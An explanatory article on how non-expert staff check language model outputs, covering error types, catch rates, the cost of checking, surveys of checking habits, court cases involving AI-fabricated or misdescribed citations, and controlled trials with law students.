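# What workplace staff can verify in language model outputs

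## What checking a model's output involves

Checking a language model's output means finding out whether the text, figures or code are right before anyone relies on them. The person who signs or sends the work is responsible for its errors. Checking has become an ordinary office task. Lawyers check draft court filings, analysts check summaries of company accounts, customer service agents check suggested replies before sending them, and programmers check code they did not write.

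A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It writes by making these predictions repeatedly. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models trained further to answer questions and follow instructions.

The polish of a model's writing doesn't indicate whether it is true. A model cites an invented court case in the same format as a real one, and gives a wrong revenue figure to as many decimal places as a correct one. A human draft often shows where it might be wrong, because people tend to hedge or write less clearly about things they don't understand well. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, compares the model to a fast and polished intern whose good and bad work sound equally confident.

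*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reviews earlier experiments in which people trusted fluent, well-structured text more, whether or not it was accurate. They also trusted text with references more, even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant. The paper also reports a survey of 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. Of those who had come across false output, 58% said they had recognized it by its poor content. That figure can only cover errors that people noticed, so it would leave out any that they missed because the text was well written. One respondent said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

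Most people who check a model's output are non-experts, which here means anyone, whatever their qualifications, who is responsible for an output but lacks the time or knowledge to redo the work. A tax lawyer reviewing a memo on shipping law is a non-expert in this sense, and so is an accountant with forty reconciliations to approve by five o'clock. Non-experts can't redo the work and compare answers, so they need a test that takes less time or knowledge.

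### Four ways to check

A reviewer can compare the output with a source, recompute it, run it, or judge it against what they already know. Comparing means looking for the claim in the document that the output cites or summarises. Recomputing means repeating a calculation from the same inputs. Running means trying an output such as code or a spreadsheet formula on test values and looking at the results. Judging can rely on anything from a specialist's certainty that a legal doctrine in the output does not exist to a vague feeling that a number is too large.

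Comparing a model's output with its sources often takes more than a mechanical check. For *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers think aloud while using a model, in most cases a version of ChatGPT, on a task from their own work. One searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found the passage only after dropping the word "theory". Text search failed for others, in some cases because the model had reworded the source. Another participant asked three times for sources on a new topic and received fabricated references in proper academic style. One set a paper aside because a tool had wrongly labelled it a "systematic review".

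Prior knowledge made these researchers suspicious of errors and helped them settle those suspicions. People who asked for a summary of a paper they knew checked parts of it, while those who asked about an unfamiliar paper often accepted the summary without checking, although the risk is generally greater there. Small successes also made the researchers less careful. One participant confirmed a quotation, then accepted the next two without checking them.

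Testing something by running it has a different weakness, because the tester must know the right answer from another source. The spreadsheet researcher Raymond Panko (2007) discusses this as the "oracle problem" in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*. Anyone can check whether a program has created a customer account, but a tester usually has no other number to compare with a cash-flow forecast. Recomputing has a related limit, since a second calculation from the same wrong input gives the same wrong result. Colleagues very commonly glance over one another's spreadsheets to see whether they look reasonable, but Panko found no evidence that this cuts error rates substantially or catches the most serious errors.

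### Which check reveals which error

| Kind of error | Example | Check that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated source: the cited case, paper or document does not exist | A brief cites a judgment that no court gave | Compare: look for it in an independent index |
| Misdescribed source: the source is real but does not say what the output claims | A real judgment, cited for the opposite of its holding | Compare: read the passage |
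| Wrong value copied from a real source | Last year's revenue in this year's column | Compare: find the figure in the document |
| Rule error: real data, but a misapplied definition, policy or law | Overtime pay for an employee whose grade does not qualify | Compare with the text of the rule, or prior knowledge |
| Calculation error | Three correct subtotals and a wrong sum | Recompute; for a formula or code, run it on a case with a known answer |
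| Omission | An exception that the draft never mentions | Prior knowledge, a checklist, or a full reading of the source |
| Faulty reasoning | Sound facts, and a conclusion that does not follow from them | Work through the argument oneself |

Fabricated sources are the easiest of these errors for a non-expert to catch, because a search can expose them without any understanding of the subject. The same search won't catch a real source that the output misdescribes. Confirming that the cited papers exist is therefore useful, but it rules out fewer errors than a reviewer might expect. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested software that verifies references, including a tool that checked only each reference's DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to articles. That tool caught 57% of the faulty references in the easiest group and about 12% and 9% in the two harder groups.

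Rule errors are also hard to catch because every figure in the output matches the source document, so comparing figures won't reveal them. The reviewer has to know which rule governs the case and then read it. An omission leaves nothing on the page to check. Panko notes that if a spreadsheet's developer forgot one of ten cost items, error-scanning software has no faulty row to find. To catch faulty reasoning, the reviewer must redo the reasoning, which a non-expert may be unable to do.

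### Catch rate, miss and false alarm

To measure how well people check, researchers often use planted errors, which are mistakes put into an output on purpose so that the researchers know what there is to catch. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer flags as wrong. A miss is a wrong output that the reviewer accepts, and a false alarm is a correct output that the reviewer flags. Psychologists call accepting a wrong output overreliance and rejecting a correct one underreliance. They use automation bias to mean the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. In studies of customer service, adherence is how often a worker uses the model's suggestion unchanged or nearly unchanged.

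If a reviewer with a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10% checks 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong, the reviewer catches 35 errors and misses 15. The reviewer also flags 95 of the 950 correct outputs. Of the 870 outputs the reviewer accepts, 15 (1.7%) are wrong, compared with 5% before the check. Of the 130 flagged outputs, nearly three in four are correct.

If the model improves, an even smaller share of flags point to real errors. With 10 wrong outputs in 1,000, the same reviewer catches 7 and raises 99 false alarms, so about one flag in fifteen points to a real error. A person who investigates flags all day at that rate will probably start to dismiss them without checking. *HALLMARK* similarly concludes that using language models to verify references is worthwhile only in a narrow range of settings: where faulty references are common, or where a human reviewer afterwards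 filters out the false alarms.

A catch rate by itself therefore says little. Someone who flags everything has a catch rate of 100%.

### When a check pays

A check is worth doing when

error rate × catch rate × loss per error > cost of the check.

In the example, the left side is 0.05 × 0.70, or 3.5%, of the loss from one error. If each check takes five minutes, checking is worthwhile only if an error that gets through would waste more than 143 minutes of someone's time, or lose the equivalent in money. If each of the 95 false alarms takes 20 minutes to clear, they add 1,900 minutes to the 5,000 minutes of checking, and the break-even loss rises to about 197 minutes.

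People rarely choose between a full check and none, and for the steps in between the comparison is between what the extra effort costs and what it adds. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives the rule for chains of AI programs that hand work to one another. Moving up to a more thorough check pays as long as

extra cost ≤ loss × (1 − g) × μ × added catch rate,

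where μ is the chance that the incoming work is already wrong and g is the chance that the current stage spoils it by a fresh mistake of its own. The term (1 − g) is there because a check on incoming work does nothing about errors that arise afterwards. When those dominate, even a perfect check has limited value. An office has the same problem when a reviewer verifies every figure in a draft and then mistypes one while tidying it up.

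*Counting the Bandages* (2026) provides figures for such a rule. In its experiment the reviewer was itself a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it saved time compared with no check only if more than 4.5% of drafts (27/600) were defective. The reviewer caught 32% of the defective drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup caught almost four times as many as the average later one because the reviewer used it on a line that looked doubtful. One lookup therefore saves time when more than about 1.6% of drafts are defective, while adding the other eight saves time only above 5.9%. The experiment had only 25 defective drafts at each level of effort, and people may be better or worse at choosing which line to check. Still, a short, well-aimed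 check can be worthwhile when errors are too rare to justify a full one.

*The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on regulated firms, argues that the effort of checking outputs limits the use of AI more than the frequency of errors does. When a model extracts set fields from documents, such as a date or policy number, checking an answer takes much less work than producing it, so the tool saves work even if staff review everything. The saving disappears in tasks that depend on judgement, because checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. The paper also recommends two tests that take almost no effort: running the same input three times to see whether the answers agree, and checking whether the cited passages exist.

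Checking an output takes mental effort and motivation as well as time. Feigh uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental energy needed to decide whether an output is accurate and appropriate. Checking is mentally demanding because a checker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be, or when to stop looking, whereas a writer generally knows when a draft is done. Each error found takes more time to correct and recheck. Motivation can also suffer, because an hour of checking may establish only that nothing was wrong, and people may grow less vigilant when the system is usually right.

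The person who saves the time is also often not the one who carries the burden. *AI Debt* traces this separation through legal practice, office work, education and publishing. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, cite a survey in which 40% of US workers had received "workslop", AI-generated content that looks good but lacks substance, from colleagues in the past month. Each instance took the recipient almost two hours to resolve. Skipping the check was rational for the sender, because checking would have taken their own time and a colleague dealt with the error instead.

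### How well people found errors before language models

People were already poor at finding errors in finished work before machines wrote any of it. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) gathers the evidence. People write roughly 95% to 99% of formulas or lines of code correctly, but they are far less accurate when they inspect work for errors. Across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, people who inspected spreadsheets found 60% of the errors on average. Single inspectors of computer code usually find 20% to 40%.

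Detection rates for individual errors vary widely around the average. In one experiment that Panko describes, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% of them found the three hardest, fewer than 60% found even the simplest, and nobody found all 14. Checkers tend to catch very few omissions. Checking in teams is the best-supported remedy. In Panko's own experiment, individuals caught 63% of errors and teams of three caught 83%, with most of the improvement in the errors that individuals found hardest. A language model can write 100 lines of code in seconds, but code inspectors do best at about 100 lines an hour, and after about an hour they find far fewer errors.

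Whether expertise helps is less settled. Panko cites a 1993 study in which experience with spreadsheets made inspectors faster but no better at finding errors. Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, found that professionals did better than students. They gave a payroll and expenses workbook with 42 planted errors to 13 professionals, most of them accountants, and 34 accounting and finance students. The professionals corrected 72% of the errors and the students 58%. Correcting is a stricter standard than flagging; on one faulty formula, 46% of the professionals noticed the error but repaired it wrongly. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the older study measured expertise badly, by asking participants to rate their own. However, their own study included few professionals, who worked at their desks without a time limit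 while the students had a class period.

In Bishop and McDaid's spreadsheet study, professionals corrected 85% of the rule violations, such as overtime for staff who were not eligible, and 79% of the formula errors, but only 68% of the data entry errors. Rule violations were easy to catch because the rules were printed on the instruction page. A reviewer who must first find out which rule applies has a harder job. People also missed errors when the rule was in plain view. One formula tested spending against a limit of 7,000, although a note on the spreadsheet gave 70,000. Only 38% of the professionals fixed it, compared with 58% of the students, perhaps because the professionals understood the logic at a glance and moved on. Overall, the number of cells a person looked at accounted for about 64% of the variation in errors corrected.

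*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) is the classic study of how well people find faults in code. Its participants, 42 students and 32 professional programmers from NASA and a contractor, tested short programs of 145 to 365 lines. Each person used three methods, one per program: reading the code and working out what it did, running it on cases drawn from its specification, and running it on cases chosen so that every statement would execute. On average, they found half of the faults.

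When people checked a program by running it, the test cases they chose made about 68% of its faults visible in the output. They noticed about 70% of those visible faults, so they found less than half of the total. People found more of the mismatches between parts of a program by reading it, and more of the faults in its branching logic by running it against the specification.

The professionals also found 50% of the faults, but they believed they had found 75%. The estimates of people who had read the code closely tracked their actual performance (a correlation of 0.79), while the estimates of people who had run it against the specification were unrelated to theirs. Watching a program work seems to make people feel they have tested it, almost regardless of how well they have.

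All these participants were looking for errors and had little else to do. An office reviewer has other work waiting and comes across errors less often. Feigh compares this to airport security, where screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones. The older figures are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well reviewers catch errors in everyday work, at least where the errors are as hard to see.

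### How often workers say they check

Staff can only catch errors in output that they check. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, has the most reliable figures on how often they do. Among employees who use AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it (24% rarely, 42% sometimes or more often), and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Yet when asked how often they verify the accuracy of AI output before using it, 56% answered most of the time or always.

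The two answers are compatible because the 66% includes anyone who has ever skipped the check, even people who usually do it, and the 56% is the share who usually check. If both percentages refer to the same group, at least 22% of it must have given both answers. Headlines that report the 66% as the share of workers who never check are wrong.

Results vary more widely in polls by companies with something to sell. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports a poll of 1,012 employed US adults by Resume Now, a résumé-building service, in which 40% said they review AI output every time, 25% most of the time, and 35% rarely or only occasionally. Only 40% of the sample had used AI tools for work, so either only about 400 people answered the question or some of those who answered had nothing to review. Ryser and colleagues cite a figure from the accounting firm EY that fewer than one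 in three users regularly verify AI output. Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster* reports a poll of 1,000 business decision-makers, 99% of whom said they spend at least some time each week checking AI outputs.

Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the questions. "Ever", "regularly" and "at least some time each week" are different thresholds, and a conscientious worker who lapsed once would meet some and not others. "Checking" also has several meanings. In the poll that Onrec covers, it ranged from a quick sense check to redoing the task by hand, and even included ignoring the output. The University of Melbourne and KPMG researchers warn that their figures may understate careless use because people like to look careful, even though the survey was anonymous. KPMG Australia, which sells advice on AI, helps fund the research partnership behind the survey, although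 it is hard to see which way that would bias the answers.

Even an honest answer would not show what share of errors people catch, given how far Basili and Selby's professionals overrated their own searches. Better evidence has to come from watching what people do. In *Do Employees Double-Check AI?*, Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana (2026) observe that research has paid limited attention to what employees do after they receive an output. They have designed an experiment around a literature review task with fabricated citations and misleading conclusions, using system logs instead of participants' own accounts to record who verifies anything.

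## Invented and misdescribed citations in court filings

The first widely known case of this kind was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two Manhattan lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that relied on court cases ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned them both, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", and appeals courts now quote that line when lawyers make the same mistake. Courts around the world have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

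Court decisions about false citations form a large public record of errors that people missed at work, and few other workplaces leave a comparable one. Opposing parties have a strong incentive to challenge a filing, and a judge who finds a false citation often explains how it got into the filing.

### Charlotin's database

Most counts of these cases rely on a database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist at HEC Paris, started in April 2025 because he could find little data on hallucinations, meaning false content that a model generates. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. According to the database's page, *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, so an opponent's allegation isn't enough.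 He makes an exception for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

About two thirds of the cases come from the United States: 1,492 of the 2,184 listed on 12 October 2026, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill (2026). The rest come from dozens of other countries. The American share is weak evidence of where the problem is worst, because Charlotin can get American court records more easily than others. Law360 Canada published a separate search of Canadian decisions, which found 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions between January 2024 and March 2026. Only seven of those decisions were from 2024.

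UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that people representing themselves account for about 60% of the cases and lawyers for about 40%. Hicks counts more than 800 cases involving licensed lawyers. The lawyers' cases matter most here because checking citations is part of a lawyer's job. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) lists 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

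*A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026), which covers more than 400 incidents up to December 2025, lists fabricated sources as the most frequent type of error and misdescribed sources as also common. Fabricated sources may rank first partly because they are quicker to expose. Many filings contain both types of error. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal case in Alabama from July 2025, lawyers who had used ChatGPT cited four fabricated cases and misdescribed one real case. The judge reprimanded them publicly, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the bar.

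The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by 23 November, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. That is plausible, but court decisions often come months after the filings they concern, so the autumn figures mostly reflect work lawyers did earlier in the year. Charlotin may also still be adding recent decisions.

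### How three filings went wrong

*United States v. Farris* was an appeal against a prison sentence. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug offences, and the trial judge had increased his sentencing level because he had played a leading role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had practised for 40 years without any disciplinary finding. In August 2025, Howe's office acquired CoCounsel, an AI tool that Thomson Reuters sells as part of Westlaw, one of the two main American legal research services. The 2026 opinion of the appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, gives the sequence of events.

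A member of Howe's staff uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. Howe then spent six hours adding to the draft in the same file and filed the brief under his own name. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572* gives the filing date as 21 October 2025. He prepared a second brief, replying to the prosecution, in the same way.

The judges found the errors themselves, after the brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", first made them suspicious. When they checked the citations, they found that the brief attributed three quotations to real sources that did not contain them. The sources were the commentary to the federal sentencing guidelines and two of the court's own earlier decisions. The judges could not find the words in any other relevant authority either, so this did not look like a mix-up between two cases.

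The brief also misdescribed what the court had decided in those two cases. It said that in *Washington* the court had reversed a sentence increase like Farris's, when the court had upheld it. In *Anthony* the court had thrown out an increase, but only because of how the trial judge had counted the people involved. The brief quoted the court as finding no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although the defendant had admitted being a supervisor.

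Howe accepted that he had failed to review and verify the draft adequately. By his account, he spent the six hours adding to it, which he could have done without opening any of the cited cases. Looking up the case names would not have revealed the problems, because every case the judges objected to was in the database.

The court removed Howe from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible disciplinary proceedings. Farris had to wait while a new lawyer started the briefing again.

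Richard Rollo signed the brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. He knew a good deal about AI and chaired the AI subcommittee at his Wilmington firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, which had a review policy. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how he prepared the brief. Rollo was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use, and used it to help draft and condense his arguments. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief on 22 January 2026 without reading the cited cases himself or rechecking the citations after their review.

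Five days later, the opposing lawyers reported fictitious citations and fabricated quotations. Rollo filed a corrected brief the next day, but the judge, Lori Will, found in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026) that it was not a real correction. It removed the quotation marks around false statements of law and kept the statements. For example, it still cited one decision for the idea that people who manage a company usually have a financial stake in its success. That decision concerned the use of company money for personal benefit and did not contain the idea. When the other side pointed this out, Rollo insisted that the authorities "are real" and supported his arguments. The cases left in the brief do appear to have been real, but he seems to have treated that as if it showed that they supported his arguments.

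Rollo's clients still won the fee dispute. In November, Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 personally. She did not penalize the firm, which had trained more than 200 employees and had a policy, in place since July 2025, requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output.

At Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York firm with more than 900 lawyers, a second review also failed to catch errors in an emergency motion that the firm filed in April 2026 in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, spotted them. Andrew Dietderich, a senior partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, then wrote an apology to the judge, which Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) quotes at length.

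Dietderich explained that the firm required two training modules on AI and instructed lawyers in its office manual to "trust nothing and verify everything". Whoever prepared the motion had not followed the AI policy. The people who carried out the firm's general citation review missed the invented citations, as well as several errors that seemed to have been made by humans. The list of corrections had about 40 items across the motion and related documents. Some were for trivial errors, such as wrong volume numbers, but others were for quotations that did not appear in the cited cases.

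The failure of that ordinary review is more worrying, because a firm can expect some people to ignore a policy on AI and relies on a second reader to catch the resulting errors. In the quoted text of the letter, Dietderich does not explain whether the reviewers opened each case or mainly checked the form of the citations.

Under American court rules, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it. The Sixth Circuit held that lawyers must verify the citations and legal propositions they submit, whatever tool they use, and that Howe could not leave supervising AI-generated work to "staff". Will called the duty nondelegable. A lawyer can ask a paralegal to check a filing but remains responsible for anything the paralegal misses.

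### Whether a case exists and whether it supports the point

As with any other source, looking up a case can show that it exists, but you have to read it to know whether it supports the point. Anyone can look up a citation in a legal database, such as the free CourtListener, which Hicks's organisation, Free Law Project, runs. Software can also check every citation in a brief against the database at once.

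Reading the relevant pages of a case takes much longer than looking the case up. If a brief cites 30 cases, looking them up at one minute each takes half an hour. Finding and reading the relevant pages at 15 minutes per case takes seven and a half hours, which is most of a working day and more time than Howe spent adding to his draft.

Searching a case for the quoted words is a quick intermediate check that would have exposed all three false quotations in *Farris*. It works only on quotations, however. If a lawyer removes the quotation marks, as Rollo did, there is nothing to search for, and the false claim is harder to detect than it was before the correction.

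Spot checks are also weak protection when a single false citation can discredit a whole brief. In the New York case *LeTennier*, a lawyer whose appeal papers contained 23 fake citations argued that 90% of the citations were accurate. The court was not persuaded and imposed a $5,000 sanction for the fakes, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. If one citation in ten is fake, a reviewer who checks five at random will find all five genuine 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At that rate, a brief with 20 citations has a 12% chance of containing no fakes.

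Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, classify errors in AI tools' answers to legal questions in a way that helps explain why misdescribed sources go unnoticed. They judge each answer on correctness, meaning whether its statements are true and address the question, and on groundedness, meaning whether the sources it cites support those statements. They count an answer as a hallucination if it contains a false statement or wrongly claims that a source supports a statement. They call an answer incomplete if it states facts without citing anything or doesn't address the question.

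A true statement with the wrong source is therefore also a hallucination, and it is particularly hard to catch. A lawyer who knows the subject will agree with the statement and can confirm that the case exists by looking it up, but will find the error only by reading the case. An expert can more easily catch a false statement attached to a real case, but a non-expert has no more reason to doubt it than to doubt a true one.

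A reviewer can read the cited case carefully and still miss some errors. When Magesh and colleagues asked the tool Lexis+ AI about abortion law, it applied the "undue burden" standard from *Casey*. *Casey* is a real case and does set out that standard, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022. A reviewer would need to know this already or consult a citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned or weakened a decision. Hicks adds that AI-written briefs can concede points unnecessarily or drop a client's strong arguments, which only a lawyer who knows the client's case is likely to notice.

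Specialist legal tools shift the balance of errors from invented citations toward misdescribed ones. They use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a legal database for documents that resemble the question and a language model writes an answer from them. Working from real cases makes the model less likely to invent one. But the search tends to select documents with similar wording, and a similarly worded case may come from another state or predate a change in the law. The model may also state a general rule even when the retrieved document sets out an exception, if the rule appeared far more often in its training data. In both situations, the reader gets a real citation with a wrong claim attached, much like those in *Farris*.

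Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to three AI legal research tools and to GPT-4, a general-purpose model, and checked the answers by hand. Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17% of its answers and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in 33%. GPT-4 did so in 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, which dates the tests to May 2024. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions and so avoided some errors.

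Berman (2026), in *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*, warns that the study appears to have tested older versions of the products, so its percentages are not a reliable estimate of the risk of a tool in late 2026. In tests of July 2025 tools by the company Vals AI, which LLRX also summarises, legal AI products were 78% to 81% accurate and human lawyers were 69% accurate. The questions and scoring differed, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't measure progress exactly. The classification of errors is less outdated than the percentages. Howe used a later product, and the errors in his briefs fit the classification exactly.

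Vendors have encouraged some of the confusion between checking that a case exists and checking what it says. In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal*, a California case from May 2025, lawyers who had used Lexis+ AI pointed out that LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free legal citations". Their filing contained one fabricated case and two misdescribed ones, according to Charlotin's entry, and the judge fined them and referred them to the bar. Magesh and colleagues observe that marketing materials often do not define "hallucination". A lawyer could easily take the phrase as a promise that the tool describes the cited cases accurately, even if the vendor means only that the cases exist.

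### Errors that never reach the database

Court decisions cannot show what share of faulty drafts reviewers catch, because errors corrected before filing leave no public trace. A case enters Charlotin's database only if the error gets past the drafter and any reviewer, an opponent or judge notices it, the judge writes about it and Charlotin finds the ruling. Even if the 800 or so cases involving lawyers were all the faulty briefs that lawyers ever filed, they could be what remained of 80,000 faulty drafts after reviewers caught 99%, or of 1,600 after reviewers caught half.

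AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a personal injury case in Louisiana in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft of a motion. The lawyer went back to the AI model Claude instead of reading the cases. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven quotations in the filed version that were either missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them. The clerk's discovery became public only because the lawyer didn't correct the draft properly.

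The database also misses errors that nobody noticed. Charlotin told NPR (2025) that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had found. Some lawyers also conceal where an error came from. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who blamed fabricated quotations on mistakenly filing a draft and didn't tell the court that he had used AI. The Justice Department's misconduct investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour.

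This makes the decline during 2026 harder to interpret. If better tools now cite real cases but misdescribe some of them, opponents and judges will notice a smaller share of the errors, and the count could fall faster than the errors do. Charlotin no longer thinks the problem is large. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. That is reasonable for the number courts have identified, at least compared with the volume of litigation, but that number doesn't show how many misdescribed cases have gone unnoticed.

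Errors in most other kinds of office work are probably even less likely to be found. Scientific American points out that court errors are comparatively easy to track because proceedings are public and lawyers face sanctions for false claims. In two of the three filings above, the errors were found by opposing lawyers, whose client was paying them to look, but a research memo or board paper usually has no reader who is paid to look for errors.

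## Law students and benefits adjudicators working with AI drafts

Court rulings about false citations cover only the errors that somebody noticed. In a controlled trial, graders assess all the finished work, and researchers can compare people who had a model's help with people who worked alone. Researchers have run several such trials with law students, and one in Colorado with state employees who handle unemployment claims.

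### Six legal tasks with two kinds of tool

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI tools with using no AI. Vincent AI, a legal research product from vLex, writes its answers from documents it retrieves from a legal database. OpenAI's o1-preview had no such database. It was an early reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering.

In October 2024, 127 law students from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan each completed six assignments. They did two with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two without AI, as Needham (2025) explains in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*. The assignments resembled a junior lawyer's work: an email to a client, a memo for a partner, an analysis of a complaint, a non-disclosure agreement, a motion to consolidate and a letter about a non-compete clause.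 Graders did not know which tool, if any, a student had used.

Both o1-preview and Vincent improved the memo, the complaint analysis and the motion. Only o1-preview improved the letter, only Vincent improved the email, and neither helped with the non-disclosure agreement. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. In an earlier trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), the older model GPT-4 made law students much faster but barely improved their work.

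Law students who used o1-preview or Vincent wrote more clearly and organized their work better, and o1-preview also deepened their legal analysis in three assignments. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that neither tool made the work consistently more accurate, and that Vincent made it less accurate in one assignment. A partner who received one of these memos would have had a more polished document that was about as likely to be wrong.

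Law360 also reports 11 hallucinations in the students' work with o1-preview, 3 with Vincent and 4 without AI. These figures cover made-up facts in general, so they may include errors other than invented sources. If every student finished every assignment, there were 254 pieces of work in each group. That is about one hallucination for every 23 pieces with o1-preview, every 85 with Vincent and every 64 without AI.

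vLex, which had given the students free access to Vincent but did not fund the trial, advertised in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that its product hallucinated less than humans did. A difference between three and four is far too small to support that. Even the gap between o1-preview and no AI could be luck. If the tool had no effect and each hallucination arose independently, 15 of them would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 4 about 12% of the time. The gap is plausible all the same, because a model with no legal database has only its training to draw on when it cites a case.

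### Reading with a model and revising with one

Schwarcz and three colleagues at Minnesota, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland and Allan Erbsen, then tested the common worry that people who have a model summarize their reading will understand less of it. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, appeared in April 2026. About 100 second- and third-year law students worked on an unfamiliar area of law, restrictions that still apply to goods after they change hands.

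Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* sets out the four tasks:

- **Summary memo (75 minutes).** Students read five legal sources and summarized the rule. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- **Comprehension test (10 minutes).** Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or the sources.
- **Client memo (60 minutes).** Everyone applied the rule to a client's situation without AI, but could consult their own summary memo.
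- **Revision (20 minutes).** Everyone used Gemini to revise the client memo.

Students who used Gemini for the summary memo finished sooner, and their memos were 50% to 70% better, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. After they lost access to the model, their comprehension was no lower than the other group's, and their client memos were better. The researchers had predicted that they would do worse.

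Schwarcz explains the result in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, a May 2026 podcast interview. He thinks Gemini helped students understand the rule more clearly and that they kept that understanding. As evidence, he notes that the advantage in the client memo disappears when the researchers adjust for the quality of the summary memo.

That adjustment can't settle the question, though, because the students had their summaries in front of them. Those who had used Gemini had better notes, and the adjustment would remove their advantage whether it came from the notes or from understanding. The multiple-choice test is better evidence because nobody could look anything up. It supports the more modest conclusion that early use of AI did not reduce comprehension, although a six-question test could miss a small loss.

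The conditions also made Gemini's summary unusually easy to check. The researchers told students to read the sources themselves, check the summary against them and ask Gemini about anything unclear. The five sources totaled 12 pages, Schwarcz wrote in a discussion at Leiter Reports, *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026). Students without AI took 69 of their 75 minutes on average, and another participant in the discussion put the Gemini group at 61. The Gemini group therefore had time to read everything, although the researchers don't know how long anyone spent reading rather than writing. A lawyer checking a draft that cites 30 cases has far more to read.

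The final revision went less well. Weak memos improved but strong ones got worse, as Law360 reports in *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. The paper describes "a modest deterioration" in many cases. Schwarcz speculates that students were tired after a three-hour session, had little time and deferred too much to Gemini. The model made small wording changes that were less precise or added repetition. A strong memo has more careful wording to lose, and writers easily overlook such changes in their own work because they already know what they meant to say.

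To find this kind of damage, the student would have to compare the new version with the old one sentence by sentence, and 20 minutes is not long for that. Looking up a case would not reveal the damage.

There are other possible explanations. Everyone revised with Gemini, so the trial can't show whether tired students would also have spoiled good memos by hand. Some of the highest scores must also have been partly luck, and those memos would tend to score lower when graded again, whatever the students did to them. Schwarcz notes that o1-preview and Vincent helped strong students as well as weak ones in the earlier trial. He suspects that the problem comes partly from late, hurried revision and not just from the model's capability.

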